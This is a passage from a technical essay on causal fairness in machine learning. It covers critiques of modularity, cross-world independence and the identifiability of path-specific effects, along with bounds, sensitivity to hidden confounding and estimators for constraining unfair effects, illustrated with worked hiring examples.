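They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without affecting the others. The natural direct effect relies on this assumption. In the hiring example, managers must respond to an applicant as a man while the applicant keeps the experience of a woman, and "man" and "woman" must keep their current meanings.

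Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem. A graph might contain an arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass on Sunday. Under modularity, one could send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturday instead without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. But Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, a relation Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call constitutive. A cause exists independently of its effect and comes before it, whereas a constituent is part of the thing itself. If you remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, it is no longer water, so you can no longer ask about the effects of water. They accept that individual Catholics may skip Mass, because their claim is about the category.

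They think sex works the same way. The usual graph for the Berkeley admissions data has one arrow from sex to department choice and another from sex to admission. But in a society that associates mathematics with men, that association is part of what it means to be a man or a woman. An admissions office that responds to an applicant's choice of department may then be responding to sex, even if the pathway is indirect in the graph.

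An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational or unkind, but this is not the kind of discrimination that worries people when an officer rejects applicants because of their sex. It would be if society treated people with attached earlobes as a type, for instance by steering them away from mathematics. Such patterns, which a causal graph represents as indirect effects, are therefore what make the direct effect discriminatory. The natural direct effect separates the two, which removes the context that gives people a reason to object.

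The hiring firm objects to the direct pathway from sex to its decisions but accepts the pathway through experience. If shorter careers are part of women's social position, the firm cannot defend its use of experience by treating experience as distinct from sex. It may have another defence, such as evidence that experience improves the work. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not hold that every use of such a feature is wrong.

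Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that one has to define race before asking about its effects. Some people define it by physical features such as skin colour and hair texture, others as a product of social arrangements. A Black applicant who "had been white" might keep the same family wealth and neighbourhood if race is skin colour, but if race is a social position, some of that wealth may change with it by definition. Two firms that define race differently could therefore constrain different effects, even with the same data and the same graph.

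### Replies to the objection

A common reply replaces race with a decision maker's perception of race. Researchers can change the name on a job application or hide a person's appearance and see whether the decision changes. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention such experiments as a way around some of the difficulties, and Kasirzadeh and Smart also discuss the idea. It works especially well for a trained model when race is one of its inputs, because anyone can change that input from 0 to 1 and read off the new prediction.

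But this settles only what the arrow from A to the prediction means. The effect of sex on years of experience builds up over a lifetime of treatment by parents, teachers and employers, so there is no single perception for an experiment to change. Even for the direct pathway, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such experiments repeat the mistake of treating race as a trait that one can isolate from its social meaning.

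Another option is to split the attribute into components, such as skin colour, name, accent and neighbourhood, and give each its own arrows. It is easier to imagine changing one of these than changing race as a whole. The earlobe example also applies here, because penalising a name is racial discrimination only if the name is connected with race. But that connection is a reason to constrain the pathway, and it does not prevent anyone from estimating the effect. Silva, who helped to devise counterfactual fairness, dismisses the objection that race consists of many parts as an "old favorite zombie".

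*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) tries to keep both the category and its components. Causal abstraction is a theory of when one variable in a simple model can stand for several variables in a more detailed one. Race can be a high-level variable made up of lower-level features, but the modeller must state which ones, and this choice can change the pathways. If marital status is one of the features that make up sex, for example, it cannot also mediate between sex and income, so the pathway through marriage that Nabi and Shpitser constrained in the Adult data would become part of the direct effect.

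A more modest reply is to give up the claim that sex causes the mediators and use the graph only to describe how the predictor treats people. Without a causal reading, the mediation formula for the direct effect on a prediction gives the average gap between the predictions for men and women with the same experience, test score and background, weighted by how common those values are among women. The firm can compute this gap and use the same training methods to keep it near zero, without asking what a woman would have been like as a man. But it can then claim only that predictions are equal on average between men and women who match on those features, not that it has removed an effect of sex.

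In Silva's account of counterfactual fairness, too, people first have to judge which influences a predictor should not contain. The counterfactual effect then turns that judgement into something an algorithm can use. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept the calculation and still ask why men and women should match on experience in particular. They propose basing that debate on constitutive diagrams, which would map the social practices that make up a category, but they give no procedure for training a predictor from one.

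## Whether the effect can be known from data

Someone who accepts that sex has a direct effect still has to estimate its size. Nobody can observe a nested counterfactual, so the estimate has to combine recorded data with assumptions. An effect is identified if the assumptions and the distribution of the recorded data allow only one value. Otherwise, even unlimited data are consistent with several values, and holding the estimate at zero may leave a large effect in place.

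### What the mediation formula assumes

*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) sets out four assumptions under which the mediation formula gives the natural direct effect.

1. A person's recorded mediator and outcome are the ones they would have if A were set to the value it already has.
2. Among people of every background, both values of A occur, and every mediator value occurs in both groups.
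3. Given the background variables X, A shares no hidden cause with the mediator or the outcome. Among people with the same A, the mediator shares none with the outcome either.
4. Given the background variables, the outcome someone would have with A = 1 and the mediator at m is independent of the mediator value the same person would have with A = 0:

$$Y(1,m) \perp M(0) \mid X \quad \text{for every } m.$$

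The last assumption is called cross-world independence, and Nabi and Benkeser consider it the most controversial. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) describes it as the key difference between the requirements for natural effects and those for simpler effects.

The formula requires cross-world independence because the natural direct effect combines results from two experiments. The first sets A to 0 and shows how the mediator is distributed. The second sets A to 1 and the mediator to m, and shows the average outcome. Neither shows how a person's mediator value in the first experiment relates to that person's outcome in the second. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* describes cross-world independence as the missing link between the two.

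To check the assumption directly, a researcher would have to set A to 0, record the mediator, return the person to their original state, and then set A to 1 while holding the mediator at its recorded value. Robins and Richardson (2010) point out in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that returning the person to their original state is usually impossible.

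Pearl's structural models imply the fourth assumption because they assume that the omitted factors behind different variables are independent. The hiring example makes this assumption about U_M, U_L and U_Y. An older class of models, due to Robins, assumes independence only within a single hypothetical world. The natural direct effect is not identified in those models.

### Two models that give the same experimental results

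A small example shows how much depends on this. Let U, V and T be fair coins that come up 0 or 1. Someone's mediator is U if A = 0 and V if A = 1. With A = 0 the outcome is always 0. With A = 1 it is 1 if the mediator equals T, and 0 otherwise:

$$M(0)=U,\quad M(1)=V,\quad Y(0,m)=0,\quad Y(1,m)=\mathbf 1[m=T].$$

In Model 1 the three coins are independent. In Model 2 T always equals U, and V is independent of both. Each experiment on A and M would give the following results.

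| Experiment | Mediator | Outcome in Model 1 | Outcome in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A = 0 | fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Set A = 1 | fair coin | fair coin, independent of the mediator | the same |
| Set A = 0 and M = m | m | 0 | 0 |
| Set A = 1 and M = m | m | fair coin | fair coin |

The two models give the same results in every row, and they would also give the same records if A were randomly assigned. But the natural direct effect, which is the chance that U equals T, is 0.5 in Model 1 and 1 in Model 2. The mediation formula gives 0.5 for both.

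The error can also hide discrimination completely. Suppose that when A = 1, the outcome is +1 if the mediator equals T and −1 otherwise. The formula now gives a direct effect of zero for both models. However, in Model 2, switching A while keeping the mediator at its old value would raise everybody's outcome by one point.

In Model 2, U affects the mediator only when A = 0 and the outcome only when A = 1, so it is not a common cause of the two in any single experiment. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, call this a cross-world confounder and try to imagine a real one. They consider the effect of knee replacement on quality of life, with walking speed as the mediator. A gene might damage natural knees, which would slow people down only if they don't have the operation, and also impair healing, which would leave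 worse scars only if they have it.

No study has found a gene with exactly these properties, but the example shows that a researcher can't justify cross-world independence just by checking for ordinary confounders.

To measure the possible error, Andrews and Didelez tried 327,680 combinations of parameters that they considered plausible for this case. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula's error never exceeded about 0.04. An error of that size can still be large relative to a small effect. In one case, the true effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. For a continuous outcome, the error reached about three standard deviations of the outcome's random noise. The largest errors occurred when the treatment, the mediator and the hidden variable interacted strongly.

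Interactions matter because cross-world independence is sufficient but not necessary for identifying the direct effect. If switching A changes a given person's outcome by the same amount at every mediator value, the direct effect doesn't depend on which mediator value that person would have had. The managers' one-point preference for men has this form, so the direct effect in the hiring example can be identified without cross-world independence.

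### Effects on the prediction

These difficulties apply to the effect on the recorded outcome. The direct effect on a prediction is easier to know, because the firm can change the entry for sex and see how the prediction changes.

Given the background variables, the prediction at fixed mediator values is a constant, so cross-world independence holds automatically. A hidden cause shared by the mediators and the real outcome is not a problem either, because the prediction depends only on its inputs. To average over everyone, the firm needs to know what experience and scores the men would have had as women, so it still has to assume that A shares no hidden cause with the mediators.

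A bound on the direct effect on predictions is thus easier to support than a claim about whether managers discriminate. But some methods need the effect on the outcome itself, which is harder to establish. Nabi and Shpitser define their fair world by bounding an effect on the modelled outcome, and causal predictive parity compares effects on the prediction with effects on the recorded outcome.

The same problem arises for pathways that involve more than one mediator. The effect along A → L → Ŷ requires L(1, M(0)), the test score of someone treated as a man but with the experience she would have as a woman. Cross-world independence must then hold between experience and the test score, which takes the place of the outcome.

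### A variable that needs two values at once

Cross-world independence is not enough for every selection of pathways. Suppose the hiring firm objects only to A → M → Y, the direct influence of experience on ratings, and accepts the pathway on which experience improves the test score. It then needs the average of

$$Y\big(0,\; M(1),\; L(0, M(0))\big).$$

Experience must take the value it would have under A = 1 where it enters the rating, and the value it would have under A = 0 where it enters the test score. Researchers call such a variable a recanting witness because its use of different values of A on different pathways resembles a witness changing their testimony. The average depends on the joint distribution of the two potential values of experience, and we can never observe both values for the same person.

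Suppose that 40% of women and 60% of men have relevant experience. Ninety percent of people with experience pass the test, as do 10% of people without it, and sex has no other effect on the test. Managers give a good rating to anyone who has experience or passes, so 46% of women get a good rating. The effect along A → M → Y alone depends on who would gain or lose experience.

| If the women in the population were men | Share with a good rating when only A → M → Y responds | Effect |
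|---|---|---|
| All those with experience would keep it, and some of the others would gain it | 64% | 18 points |
| Their experience as men would be unrelated to their experience as women | 77% | 31 points |
| Those with experience would lose it, and all the others would gain it | 96% | 50 points |

The data are the same in all three cases. Robins and Richardson discuss two extra assumptions that restore identification in a graph of this kind. One is that the two potential values are independent, as in the second row. The other is that people keep their rank when A changes, as in the first row. The two assumptions lead to different formulas, and because neither restricts the recorded data, we cannot choose between them empirically. Robins and Richardson advise against making such assumptions just to obtain an answer.

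The linear hiring model could nevertheless give an effect of 3 for this pathway because its rating equation adds 1.5M and L separately. The average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms vary together, so the effect is 1.5 times the average difference in experience, or 1.5 × 2. The firm can check in its data whether experience and test scores interact in their effect on ratings. If they do, the single number a linear program outputs for the pathway will have no basis.

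A firm that cares about predictions can choose a predictor in which experience and test scores enter as separate terms. The effect along A → M → Ŷ is then identified even when the managers' own ratings contain an interaction, but the predictor can't use that interaction.

Avin and colleagues worked out which selections are identified in general. According to Robins and Richardson, their results imply that for a selection to be identified, every arrow leaving A must carry a single value of A to everything that follows. The hiring graph has three such arrows, to experience, the test and the rating. Each can carry 0 or 1, so 8 of the 16 possible selections from the graph's four pathways are identified, including the trivial ones that contain no pathway or all of them. The other 8 separate the two pathways through experience, so a firm that relies on the graph alone has to accept both of those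 pathways or reject both.

### Hidden causes shared by a mediator and the outcome

An ordinary hidden cause, such as good health, reduces the choice further. Good health might help people stay in work and also improve their ratings. Suppose health is part of both U_M and U_Y and gives them a covariance of 0.5, while each still has variance 1. The managers still give 1.5 points for a year of experience and 1 point for being a man.

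The firm has no data on health, and regresses ratings on sex, experience and test scores.

| Coefficient in the rating equation | True value | Value the regression finds |
|---|---|---|
| Being a man | 1 | 0 |
| A year of experience | 1.5 | 2 |
| A point on the test | 1 | 1 |

The regression shows no direct effect, even though managers give every man an extra point. Men average two more years of experience than women, so a woman with as much experience as a man has usually overcome a disadvantage, and she tends to be healthier than he is. Her better health raises her rating enough to offset his extra point. Collecting more data would not correct the estimate, and it would make the firm more confident in it.

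The regression is still the best linear predictor, and the firm could truthfully say that sex has no direct effect on its predictions. But this would not show that the managers are fair, and if the firm tried to match the effect of experience in the records, it would aim for 4 points along A → M → Y instead of 3.

Nabi and Shpitser show that the natural direct effect is not identified in a graph with this structure. Here the arrows from A to experience and from A to the rating have to carry the same value. Only 4 of the 16 selections meet this condition: nothing, everything, A → L → Y alone, and everything except A → L → Y. These do not include the combination that the hiring firm objected to in earlier sections, A → Y with A → L → Y.

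### Cutting arrows or enlarging the set of pathways

The best remedy is to measure the hidden cause or find a reliable proxy for it. If neither is possible, researchers disagree about what to do.

One response, which Nabi and Shpitser attribute to Zhang, Wu and Wu, is to delete arrows from the graph until the effect is identified. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success". If the original graph expresses what the analyst believes, including which pathways are discriminatory, a correction made in a different graph gives no reason to expect fair decisions in the real world.

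In the original hiring example, without the hidden cause, suppose the firm objects only to A → M → Y and deletes the arrow from the test to the rating, so that experience is no longer a recanting witness. It then leaves test scores out of the rating equation. The coefficients of sex and experience absorb the test's influence, so the firm finds an effect of 5 along A → M → Y, where the true value is 3, and a direct effect of −2, where the true value is +1. The negative direct effect would lead it to conclude wrongly that managers favour women.

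For settings such as predicting reoffending, Nabi and Shpitser reject the argument that a rough correction is better than none. They would rather admit failure now and find a better method later than apply a correction that preserves discrimination. The example supports them, since the repair can get even the direction of an effect wrong. But their position leaves a court that has to use some score today without guidance from this method.

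They themselves suggest keeping the graph and constraining a larger set of pathways that includes the unfair ones and whose combined effect is identified. If health is a hidden cause, a firm that objects only to the direct pathway could constrain every pathway except A → L → Y. In the hiring example, the constrained pathways have a combined effect of 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.

This works only if the combined effect is at least as large as the unfair one, which Nabi and Shpitser would ensure by assuming all the pathways have the same sign. If managers instead took 5 points off every man's rating, the direct effect of −5 would cancel the 5 points men gain through experience. The combined effect would be zero and would meet any bound without correction. Even when the signs agree, the firm has to remove the effect of experience along with the effect it objects to in order to bring the 6 points to zero.

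### Bounds on the effect

Another response is to give up on a single value and compute a range. For a yes-or-no outcome and mediator, Robins and Richardson derive one that does without cross-world independence. The nested counterfactual satisfies

$$\sum_m \max\{0,\; p_m + e_m - 1\} \;\le\; E[Y(1,M(0))] \;\le\; \sum_m \min\{p_m,\; e_m\},$$

where p_m is the share of people with A = 0 whose mediator is m, and e_m is the average outcome with A = 1 and the mediator at m. The reasoning is simple. The people who would have mediator m without the switch and also succeed at m with it can't outnumber either group alone. If the two shares add up to more than 1, the groups must overlap by at least the excess. Subtracting E[Y(0)] gives the range for the direct effect.

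For the coin models, the range runs from 0 to 1, so experiments show only that the effect isn't negative. The range is narrower in Pearl's training programme example, where the mediation formula gave a direct effect of 0.32, but without cross-world independence the effect could be anything from −0.04 to 0.56.

A range that contains both zero and a large effect is of little use for training. Each mediator value adds the smallest of p_m, 1 − p_m, e_m and 1 − e_m to the width of the range. If a mediator splits people fairly evenly, the range is narrow only when the outcome is nearly certain at each mediator value. A program constrained to keep the whole range close to zero in a fair world would therefore push its outcome model towards probabilities of 0 or 1, whether or not anyone was treated unfairly.

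*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives valid bounds on the natural direct effect when there are two mediators in sequence, like experience and the entrance test, and only the cross-world assumption fails. Nabi and Benkeser report that other researchers have derived bounds for mediators with more than two values and have used linear programming to find the narrowest possible range in some discrete models. They also cite 2025 work showing that the simple bounds are not always the narrowest. Additional assumptions, for example that A never lowers the mediator, can also narrow a range, but the firm would need a reason to believe them.

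Fairness researchers have also used bounds. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) cites *PC-Fairness* (Wu and colleagues, 2019) for bounds on fairness effects that data can't determine for various reasons. Yan and colleagues (2026) computed bounds on the share of people harmed along each pathway to allow for not knowing how one person's two outcomes are related. They still assumed cross-world independence to obtain the distribution of each outcome. Without that assumption, their already wide ranges would have to be wider.

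### Changing the question

Interventional effects avoid the problem by giving each person a random draw from the distribution of mediator values under A = 0, instead of the value that person would have had. Identifying them requires only the first three assumptions. If there is a single mediator and each person's draw comes from the distribution for people with the same background, the ordinary mediation formula gives the effect. A firm could keep its training program unchanged and make a weaker claim about the result.

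The interventional direct effect does not preserve the link between a person and their own mediator. It is 0.5 in both coin models. In the version where the outcome is +1 or −1, it is zero, even though everyone in Model 2 has a natural direct effect of one point. The legal test that Pearl quoted depends on what would have happened to the same employee with everything else the same, and an average over randomly reassigned experience doesn't show that.

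Nabi and Benkeser add that the size of an interventional effect depends on the distribution from which mediator values are drawn, and that hardly anyone would carry out such an intervention. Doctors, for instance, rarely assign patients a random mediator value. Andrews and Didelez warn that interventional direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect, particularly when A affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

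Separable effects are tied more closely to real experiments because they divide A into parts. Pearl's argument for natural effects used the example of a nicotine-free cigarette. If nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the smoke harms it only in other ways, people who smoked this cigarette would have a non-smoker's blood pressure but still be exposed to the rest of the smoke. Robins and Richardson show that under these assumptions, an ordinary trial could measure the cross-world quantity.

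In hiring, the two parts of A could be the sex an applicant has lived as and the sex an employer perceives. Changing the name on an application varies only the second. This experiment could distinguish the two coin models, which no experiment on A as a whole can do. It works better for decisions based on a written application than for ratings by managers who have worked with someone for a year.

Nabi and Benkeser propose another approach, which assumes that some baseline characteristic, the susceptibility marker, is unaffected by A and determines the value a two-valued mediator would take under a reference value of A. In a vaccine trial, the marker might show who would be infected without the vaccine. If the marker is recorded, researchers can compare people with the same marker value within one world, so they no longer have to guess how the two worlds are related. In the coin example, a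 record of U would be enough to tell the models apart.

People without the marker must never have the mediator, whatever their value of A, and people with it must always have the mediator under the reference value. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that these conditions are plausible in most settings. They look especially hard to meet in discrimination cases, because a marker for experience would have to indicate, before someone's career began, whether that person would have gained experience as a member of the other sex.

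### Training when hidden causes may be present

A firm may also suspect that a hidden cause affects both A and the mediators, which would undermine even a constraint on predictions. This is less of a worry for sex, which is settled at conception, than for immigration status. Schröder and colleagues give the example of a bank that doesn't want its predictions of loan default to depend on whether an applicant is an immigrant worker. Race may be related to both immigration and credit history, but many countries forbid banks to record it.

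Schröder and colleagues bound the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap, allowing hidden causes that link A to the outcome, to the mediators or to the background variables. They know of only one earlier study of how sensitive fairness is to hidden confounding, by Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues in 2019. That study concerns counterfactual fairness, allows hidden causes only between recorded attributes other than A, and assumes that omitted factors enter the equations as additive noise.

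The user has to say how strong the hidden causes could be. For a two-valued attribute, the assumption amounts to

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{P(a\mid x,u)\,/\,\big(1-P(a\mid x,u)\big)}{P(a\mid x)\,/\,\big(1-P(a\mid x)\big)} \;\le\; \Gamma .$$

Here u is the hidden cause. With Γ = 1, u carries no information about A beyond what the background variables provide. With Γ = 2, learning u could at most double or halve the odds that a person belongs to a given group. The mediator and the outcome each have their own sensitivity parameter, Γ_M and Γ_Y. The bounds on a prediction need only Γ_M, because the predictor is a known function of its inputs.

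In an invented example, half the applicants with a certain background are men, and 20% of the men and 10% of the women hold a management certificate. The predictor gives one point for the certificate. If there are no hidden causes, the effect of sex on the score through the certificate is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 points.

With Γ_M = 2, the share of women who would hold the certificate if they were men could be between 10% and 40%, or half to twice the men's 20%. Averaging this with the men's actual share gives between 15% and 30% of people holding the certificate if everyone were a man. The same calculation gives between 7.5% and 15% if everyone were a woman. The effect through the certificate then lies between 0 and 0.225.

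To keep this effect below 0.05, a firm has to halve the weight of the certificate if it ignores hidden causes, and cut the weight to about 0.22 if it wants to be safe up to Γ_M = 2. Even if equal shares of men and women held the certificate, the effect could be as large as 0.075 in either direction, so under a limit of exactly zero the predictor could not use the certificate at all. Protecting against hidden causes therefore means relying less on mediators along the constrained pathways.

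Schröder and colleagues build such limits into the training of a neural network.

1. Two auxiliary networks learn how A depends on the background variables and how the mediator depends on A and the background variables.
2. For the current predictor, the program computes the highest and lowest values of the direct, indirect and spurious parts that Γ_M permits.
3. It takes whichever value is further from zero for each part and compares it with the limit that the user has set.
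4. It adjusts the predictor to reduce the prediction error together with an augmented Lagrangian penalty for these worst cases.
5. After each round it updates the multipliers. It stops once all three parts are within their limits and the prediction error is low enough.

The data do not determine Γ. Schröder and colleagues suggest comparing the hidden cause with a recorded one, for instance by assuming the hidden cause is no stronger than some multiple of the recorded one. Alternatively, users can raise Γ until the range includes zero. The value at which this happens shows how strong the hidden causes would have to be for the data to be compatible with fairness.

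In simulated data with a known causal structure, estimates that ignored the hidden causes differed from the true effects, but the ranges contained the true effects once Γ was large enough. Schröder and colleagues then compared three networks in a simulation where a hidden cause linked A to the outcome. The table gives the average range for each part over five runs.

| Network | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
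|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Constraint that ignores hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

The worst-case constraint brought the direct effect closest to zero, but the comparison provides little evidence about hidden causes. The second network's range for the direct effect is only 0.01 wide and includes the value it would have with no hidden causes, so an ordinary check would have detected nearly all of its direct effect of 0.05. The effect also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ordinary constraint seems to have missed its own target in some runs, perhaps because training did not converge.

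In a test on real data, Schröder and colleagues predicted the length of prison sentences for drug offenders from the US Survey of Prison Inmates, with race as A and the prisoner's history as the mediator. They suspect that such data leave out some causes, including family background and birthplace. The unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case network predicted similar lengths for both groups.

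That result follows almost directly from the constraint. The three parts make up the gap between the groups, so a network that keeps them all near zero must predict similar averages for the groups. A network that ignored hidden causes would also have predicted similar averages if it met its limits on all three parts.

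## Whether the trained model meets the constraint

Even if no hidden cause interferes and the data determine the unfair effect, the training program must estimate that effect from a limited number of records, using models that may be wrong. It holds only the estimate at zero, so the finished predictor can still have a nonzero unfair effect on real applicants.

### Three estimators of the direct effect

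Take an invented firm with equal numbers of men and women, no background variables, and one mediator, a professional licence.

| | Share of women | Share of men | Women's average rating | Men's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a licence | 80% | 40% | 10 | 10.7 |
| With a licence | 20% | 60% | 12 | 14 |

The natural direct effect compares men and women at women's licence rates, so it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.96 points. Nabi and Shpitser describe several ways to estimate it from records, three of which matter here.

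The plug-in estimator uses fitted models in the mediation formula, where the calculation above used the true averages. It requires both the outcome model and the model of the mediator's distribution among women to be correct.

The inverse-probability-weighted (IPW) estimator does without an outcome model. It reweights the men until they resemble women in their mediators, and compares their recorded outcomes with the women's:

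$$\hat\theta_{\text{IPW}} = \frac1n\sum_i \hat D(Z_i)\,Y_i .$$

The weight D̂ estimates the gradient D from the closed-form predictor. It is the mediator ratio divided by the probability of the person's sex, with a minus sign for women. Here each man without a licence counts twice (0.8/0.4) and each man with one counts as a third (0.2/0.6). The men's weighted average is 11.36 and the women's average is 10.4, so the difference is again 0.96. The weights require correct models of the mediator in both groups and of A given the background variables.

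The augmented estimator uses all three models. Write f̂ for the outcome model, g(m, c) for the difference it predicts between a man and a woman with the same m and c, and ḡ(c) for the average of g under the women's mediator model. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{aug}} = \frac1n\sum_i\Big[\,\bar g(C_i) + \frac{1-A_i}{\hat p(0\mid C_i)}\big(g(M_i,C_i)-\bar g(C_i)\big) + \hat D(Z_i)\big(Y_i-\hat f(Z_i)\big)\Big].$$

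The first term is the plug-in estimate. The second term corrects it where women's recorded mediators differ from the mediator model's predictions, and the third corrects it where recorded outcomes differ from the outcome model's predictions.

The next table shows what happens when a model is wrong but data is plentiful. The wrong outcome model gives men without a licence a rating of 11.0 instead of 10.7. The wrong mediator model puts the share of men without a licence at four ninths (44.4%) instead of 40%.

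| What is wrong | Plug-in | IPW | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Outcome model | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Mediator model for men | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Both | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The augmented estimator is triply robust, meaning that it approaches the true effect as the data grow if any two of the three models are right. Nabi and Benkeser prove a similar result for the combined effect along A → Y and A → L → Y. There, the estimator works if any two of the following are right: the model of A, the model of M, and the outcome model and model of L taken together.

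The augmented estimate is off by only 0.02 even when both models are wrong, because their errors multiply. The outcome model alone causes an error of 0.24, and the weight for men without a licence is 10% too low, so about a tenth of that error remains. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) prove this product rule for another path-specific effect in their paper *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*. If the errors in the outcome regressions and in the weights both shrink in proportion to one over the fourth root of the sample size, their product shrinks in proportion to one over the square root. Flexible machine learning models can therefore still give a precise estimate, even though their errors often shrink slowly as the sample grows.

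### Rare combinations and large weights

The product rule describes large samples. In small ones, a few people with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

Suppose that half the women but only 1% of the men have no licence. A man without a licence then gets a weight of 50, and a man with one gets a weight of about 0.5. Suppose also that women's ratings average 10 without a licence and 12 with one, and men's average 11 and 13, so the direct effect is exactly 1. The firm has records on 100 men. Even if it knows the correct weights and everyone gets the average rating for their group, the IPW estimate depends on how many of those men happen to have no licence.

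| Men without a licence among the 100 | Probability | IPW estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | −4.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 18% | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 6% | 11.9 | 0.5 |

The last column divides the men's weighted sum by the total of their weights instead of by 100. This self-normalisation removes most of the variation, but it can't correct for groups missing from the sample. In the first row, the sample contains no unlicensed men, so the estimate compares licensed men with all women.

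Rare combinations of A and background variables make the weights even larger, because the gradient also divides by the probability of A. Where one person in ten is a man, a weight of 50 becomes 500. Firms can cap the weights to make the estimate steadier, but this introduces an error that more data will not remove.

With dozens of mediators, even the ratio itself is hard to estimate. Zhang, Jung and colleagues use Bayes' rule to avoid modelling the mediators' distribution:

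$$\frac{p(m\mid A{=}0,c)}{p(m\mid A{=}1,c)} = \frac{P(A{=}0\mid m,c)}{P(A{=}1\mid m,c)}\times\frac{P(A{=}1\mid c)}{P(A{=}0\mid c)} .$$

Estimating the right-hand side requires only ordinary classifiers that predict sex or race from the other variables. But the better the mediators predict someone's sex, the closer the predicted probabilities come to 0 or 1, which makes the ratio more extreme and the constraint harder to estimate.

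Zhang, Jung and colleagues encountered this problem in a study of intensive care. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, tend to overestimate it for patients with dark skin. The researchers wanted to know how much of the effect of race on mechanical ventilation passes through oxygen readings. Their Boston data cover about 4,900 admissions, with roughly ten white patients for every Black patient.

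They tested their estimators on artificial data modelled on these records, with 32,000 admissions per sample and a true effect of 0.001. The ordinary augmented estimator had an average error of 0.025, with a standard error of 0.176. Self-normalising the weights reduced both to 0.004. On the actual Boston records, the two versions gave nearly the same estimates for the rate of ventilation, at −0.47 and −0.46 percentage points.

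The study estimates effects and does not train a constrained predictor, but the instability matters for training too. If random error makes an estimate 0.1 too low, a program that subtracts the estimated effect leaves an effect of about 0.1 in the predictor and reports the remaining effect as zero.

### Which effect the firm should subtract

In 2018, Nabi and Shpitser advised against relying on the outcome model to estimate the constrained effect. Developers usually choose that model for how well it predicts new data, often after trying many candidates and shrinking coefficients, and the best predictor need not be a correct model of the outcome. A wrong outcome model can bias the plug-in estimate, so constraining that estimate may not remove discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser recommended the IPW and augmented estimators, which remain correct as long as the models of A and the mediator are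 right.

They supported this with a simulation of 4,000 records in which the direct effect was about 3. With a wrong outcome model, the plug-in estimator gave 2.7. They then fitted the models under the constraint that the plug-in estimate lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The augmented estimator gave 3.07 for the constrained models, which suggests that the constraint had not reduced the direct effect.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the augmented estimator uses recorded outcomes, which training does not change. If the models of A and the mediator are right, the estimate approaches the effect in the records whatever outcome model is used, even one with no direct effect. A result near 3 therefore confirms that the records contain an effect of 3, but does not show how much of it remains in the fitted outcome model.

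Nabi and Benkeser reach nearly the opposite advice for their closed-form method, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient D from a fitted predictor f̂. With θ̂ as the estimated effect and κ as the mean square of D, the effect that remains is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PSE}\Big(\hat f-\frac{\hat\theta}{\kappa}D\Big) &= \mathrm{PSE}(\hat f)-\frac{\hat\theta}{\kappa}\,E[D^2]\\
&= \mathrm{PSE}(\hat f)-\hat\theta .
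\end{aligned}$$

The remaining effect is the effect of A in the firm's fitted model minus the estimate the firm subtracts. It is zero only if the estimate equals the effect in the fitted model, whether or not that model describes the managers correctly.

At the firm with the wrong outcome model, that model has a direct effect of 1.20, while the managers' ratings have a direct effect of 0.96. The plug-in estimator gives 1.20, and the IPW and augmented estimators give 0.96.

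| Prediction | Fitted model | After subtracting 1.20 | After subtracting 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without a licence | 10.00 | 10.45 | 10.36 |
| Women with a licence | 12.00 | 12.45 | 12.36 |
| Men without a licence | 11.00 | 10.10 | 10.28 |
| Men with a licence | 14.00 | 13.85 | 13.88 |
| Direct effect on the prediction | 1.20 | 0 | 0.24 |

With the better estimate of the managers' behaviour, the predictor still has 1.20 − 0.96 = 0.24 points of unfair effect. This is the error in the plug-in estimate that the augmented estimator corrected in the earlier table.

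The two pieces of advice concern different methods. In the 2018 method, the estimate defines a fair world. A firm using the IPW or augmented estimator then predicts from background variables alone, averaging over sex and mediators, so applicants with the same background get the same prediction whatever their sex. The 2024 predictor uses each applicant's own sex and mediators, so any effect left in the fitted function can change that applicant's prediction. A firm auditing its managers should therefore prefer the augmented estimator, but a firm correcting its own model should measure the effect in that model.

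To estimate the natural direct effect, the firm only has to switch each woman's recorded sex and average the change in the prediction, weighting each woman by 1/P(woman | background). In the example, the prediction rises by 1 for the 80% without a licence and by 2 for the rest, which gives 1.20. This needs no recorded outcomes or mediator ratios. If the pathway through a test is also unfair, each woman's prediction as a man must also be weighted by how common her test score is among comparable men relative to comparable women. Nabi and Benkeser include this as an "alternative IPW" estimator.

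The correction still uses D, so errors in the mediator model can leave some effect even when the firm subtracts the right number. With the wrong mediator model from the earlier table, subtracting 1.20 overshoots, and the remaining effect is −0.07.

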